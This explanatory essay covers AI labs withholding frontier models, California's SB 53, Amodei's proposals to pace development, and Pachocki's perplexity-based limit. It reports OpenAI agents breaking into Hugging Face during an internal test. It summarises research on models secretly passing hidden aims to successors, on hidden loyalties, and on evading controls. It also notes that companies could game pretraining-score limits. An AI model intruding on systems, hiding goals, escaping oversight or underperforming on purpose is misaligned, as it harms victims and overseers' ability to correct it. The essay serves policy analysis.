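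The laboratories' own figures suggest a moderate speed-up. Anthropic estimates that its research as a whole moved less than twice as fast with Mythos Preview as before. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) mentions that Claude now writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. That is a large share, but researchers who no longer type code still have to wait for experiments to finish.

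OpenAI's progress in the first stage of training sped up sharply in 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

If computing power matters that much, a company that stops selling its models gives up much of the money that pays for progress. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept selling theirs. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra the same month and cut Astra's prices. The companies probably wouldn't have sold such strong models so cheaply if they had thought their best finished models were worth more inside. Either company may still have delayed some releases to use the models internally first,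 and outsiders couldn't easily distinguish that from a delay for safety testing.

People have suspected the companies of hoarding models before. In January 2025, The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* speculated that OpenAI had already built GPT-5 and was withholding it because it was worth more inside the company. The essay called this pure speculation, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. The essay also discussed a better-documented case, Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model that Anthropic trained in 2024 and never released. Bloomberg reported that the model was better than its predecessor, but not by enough to justify its size and cost. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had used it to help train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model that Anthropic did sell.

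A company may keep a large model internal for a reason unrelated to superintelligence. The model can be too expensive to offer to millions of people but well worth running to train a cheaper one. The company then sells the cheaper model, so customers still get much of the benefit.

If models sped up research much more, say tenfold, a company would lose a great deal of progress for every chip it used to serve customers, and its investors might agree to wait for revenue. SSI's plan would then make commercial sense as well. The companies' behaviour in November 2026 suggests that their models weren't yet speeding up research that much.

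### The dangers of a model nobody outside can see

The worst known incident of 2026 involved models that OpenAI hadn't released. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test inside the company. Withholding the models from customers protected nobody, because the danger came from the models' own conduct and the weak barriers around them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

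A company also finds some flaws only when millions of people use a product in ways its testers didn't expect. If it keeps a model internal, it doesn't learn about those flaws, but it avoids exposing those people to them.

"AI Behind Closed Doors" (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes two dangers in such a company. If the company hands more and more of its research to its own models, one with aims its developers don't know about could pass those aims on to its successors or give itself more computing power, and each generation would make the work harder for people to follow. Even if its models behave as intended, a company whose AI rapidly improves itself in private could become far more powerful than its competitors, or even than its government, before anyone outside noticed. Stix and colleagues wanted companies to decide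 in advance which internal uses to allow, who may approve them, and what to tell governments.

"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, focuses on what the people in charge might do. Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse. AI systems that can do their work would remove that obstacle. The authors worried about systems that obey a single leader, models trained with hidden loyalties that persist when other institutions adopt them, and a small group having sole access to the strongest abilities in planning, persuasion and hacking.

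Keeping the best models inside the company makes the last of these conditions more likely. It also makes hidden loyalties harder to find, because fewer people examine the model. Zuckerberg defended open weights out of a similar fear of concentrated power, but addressing the danger Forethought describes doesn't require giving the weights to everyone. Several parts of government and some independent auditors could be given access to the same model so that no group has it alone.

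The scenario is speculative, since no current model could run an army or a ministry, and a leader would still have to get past colleagues who might object. But the argument for secrecy holds only if those colleagues are reliable. If outsiders can't see the model, the public depends on a few hundred employees to notice a problem and speak up. The sources in the Axios article felt that their executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

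Some people see it as a compromise for a company to sell what its model produces but keep the model itself. Mills describes the idea that the top companies could keep frontier intelligence in-house and offer products for business, science and mathematics. OpenAI has in effect done this with its mathematical proofs, which outsiders can check but can't use to hack a bank. But a company that used its private model to design drugs or trade shares would be competing with its own customers, who couldn't buy the same tool.

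### What the law requires

Few laws cover models that a company doesn't release. The clearest is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any of these assessments, normally every three months. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

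Developers must also report certain serious incidents, such as when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. But they don't need permission to use a model internally, and they don't have to publish the required report on each new frontier model until they deploy it to others. The summaries of internal risk are not public.

The stricter duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A laboratory that sells nothing could therefore build an extremely capable model and avoid them, although it would still have to report serious incidents. Lawmakers presumably chose the threshold to spare start-ups. Revenue is a reasonable guide to size for most companies, but not for one with SSI's original plan.

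Most of the duties that the European Union's AI Act sets for general-purpose models apply when a company puts a model on the market, so they may not cover a model used only for a company's own research. The US government has no general power to approve internal use. In June, the Commerce Department's export order on Fable 5 briefly applied inside Anthropic because it covered the company's foreign staff, but the order was based on people's nationality and had little to do with whether the model was under control.

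### Slowing development instead of release

If an internal model can be as dangerous as a released one, restricting customers' access addresses only part of the danger. Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Doing so would not reduce the dangers of internal use. The head of Anthropic and OpenAI's head of research proposed limiting development itself.

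Amodei gave two reasons in his September essay. AI had begun to speed up AI development that summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two because they could study what goes wrong in current models.

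He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from the testing organisation METR have had such access since mid-October. This partly answers, at Anthropic, Apollo Research's complaint that nobody outside can see internal models.

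On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Common Dreams summarises in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally, a requirement that would go further than the Californian law. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before increasing capabilities further.

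Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day waiting period, during which a new frontier model may help with safety research but not with making future models more capable. Its length matters a great deal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. At that pace, 14 days is about a fifth of the time between models, whereas 90 days would stop each model from helping with the next one, though it could still help with the one after that. A waiting period also reduces the advantage of keeping a model inside the company, because the company has to wait before using it for the research that makes it so valuable there.

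Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He wanted time to improve the model's security and its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling the six-week delay "very substantial". He put the usual gap between leading American laboratories at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese developers at no more than a year. If the lead over China is six to 12 months, the delay uses up between a ninth and a quarter of it, and perhaps half of a three-month lead over an American rival. The same article claims that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. That would be a larger restriction than any Anthropic has imposed since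 Mythos Preview, but the claim needs confirmation because the site reposts partisan commentary.

The delay is a stronger sign of restraint than withholding a finished model, because it slows Anthropic's own research, which restricting Mythos Preview did not do. But only Anthropic knows whether the model would have been ready to train in November, and a delay as short as six weeks could have come from late chips or an unfinished data set.

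Anthropic's finances also give people reasons to doubt the company. It listed its shares in November, and according to Mowshowitz, it told investors in its prospectus that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of the second essay. Investors evidently didn't expect the slowdown to hurt the company much. They may also have thought that a law along these lines would hurt its competitors more.

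Critics attacked the plan from opposite sides. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence, and Casar argued that slowing down was not enough. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a company that makes AI videos, objected that Amodei had explained how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also argued that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would keep newcomers out. That argument is weaker if the rules apply only to companies at the frontier, since anyone who can pay to build a frontier model can pay for lawyers. His objection about officials is serious, because the Fable 5 order involved a private letter and allowed no appeal.

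Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of trying to lead the field so that rivals copy its safety practices, which Amodei calls a race to the top. Amodei claims that this often works through recruitment, because rivals adopt a practice when job candidates say they chose Anthropic for it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic thereby encourages others to race to superintelligence too, and that its safety standards are not high enough to justify this.

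Governments had already rejected the idea once. Trump answered the September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep American control of the technology. Amodei gave Chinese critics some grounds for this charge by also supporting tighter controls on chips. Punto Informatico thinks a law has better prospects in the Democratic-majority Congress that takes office in January 2027, but Trump could veto it.

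### A number for how far models have come

Any agreement to slow down needs a way to measure progress that companies can't easily dispute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested one on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants companies to compare how well their models predict text after pretraining, before any training to chat or reason at length. He also published OpenAI's own figures, though companies usually treat such figures as trade secrets.

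At each point in a passage, a model gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average of −ln p over the passage, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better. Suppose a model gives the right token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 at four points. The losses are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 0.83. The bad prediction at the fourth point accounts for more than two-thirds of the total.

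To keep the test fair, OpenAI uses text that its models haven't seen in training. The text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table converts the scores into typical probabilities (strictly, geometric means), on the usual assumption that the scores use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Model or ability | Typical probability of the right token |
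|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation | 37% |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| 0.819 | Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 44% |
| about 0.76 | An OpenAI model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further abilities that Pachocki expects but can't name | 50–51% |

The differences look small, but Pachocki argues that important abilities appeared as the score fell, and that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He thinks AI could find a series of fundamental improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than researchers learn to monitor the results. He therefore proposed limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would promise not to cross until they reached a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's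 written reasoning.

Such a limit would apply before anyone decided whether to release a model, so a company couldn't avoid it by keeping the model internal. But PYMNTS points out that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date.

Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledged. The most serious is that the score measures only pretraining. Reasoning at length makes a model much more capable without changing its score. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same score although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed most of the reasoning models that followed.

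Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200 longer tokens, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, so the second looks much worse. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested dividing the loss by the length of the text instead. Microsoft could report a comparable score for MAI-2 only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test data.

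A low score doesn't guarantee correct answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a less accurate model can have better perplexity if it is more confident. For example, a cautious model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 on each of ten yes-or-no questions gets them all right and scores 0.60. A bolder model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 nine times and 0.3 once gets one wrong but scores 0.17, which is far better. Over a huge amount of text, models that predict better have also tended to be more capable, so this matters more when choosing between two similar models than when tracking one company's models over several years.

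Some of what people write is impossible to predict, so the score has a floor, but nobody knows how low it is. The floor is the constant c in the loss formula that OpenAI published with GPT-4, and the company kept its value secret. If the floor were 0.5, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would be 23 percent of the improvement still possible. If it were 0.65, the same fall would be 55 percent. A limit expressed as a score could therefore be much stricter or looser than it looks. The researcher Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve partly reflects how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that the test data was small.

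OpenAI took a commercial risk by publishing the figures, as Pachocki said, because they show competitors where it stands. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, such knowledge makes a close race more dangerous. But companies can't agree on a limit if none of them will reveal how close they are to it, and these figures don't show a rival how to build a better model. The figures also make OpenAI look good. Microsoft's new model was roughly level with the one underlying GPT-5.6 Sol.

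Anthropic hadn't published comparable figures. Mowshowitz says it may have been unable to, because securities law limits what a newly listed company can say, and those limits apply to Anthropic until 14 December. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, suspects that METR's evaluators have already seen the figures and that Anthropic removed them from the public version of METR's report.

If companies do agree on a limit, each will have a reason to look less capable than it is. A company could leave some kinds of code out of its pretraining data so that its model scores badly on a test made of code, then teach the model to program later. Outside evaluators with access to the training process might catch this, so Pachocki's limit probably won't work without Amodei's evaluators. A limit would also stop the leading company first and give the others time to catch up. When the companies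 met the milestone and the limit rose, several might start again from the same point, with none far enough ahead to take extra precautions.
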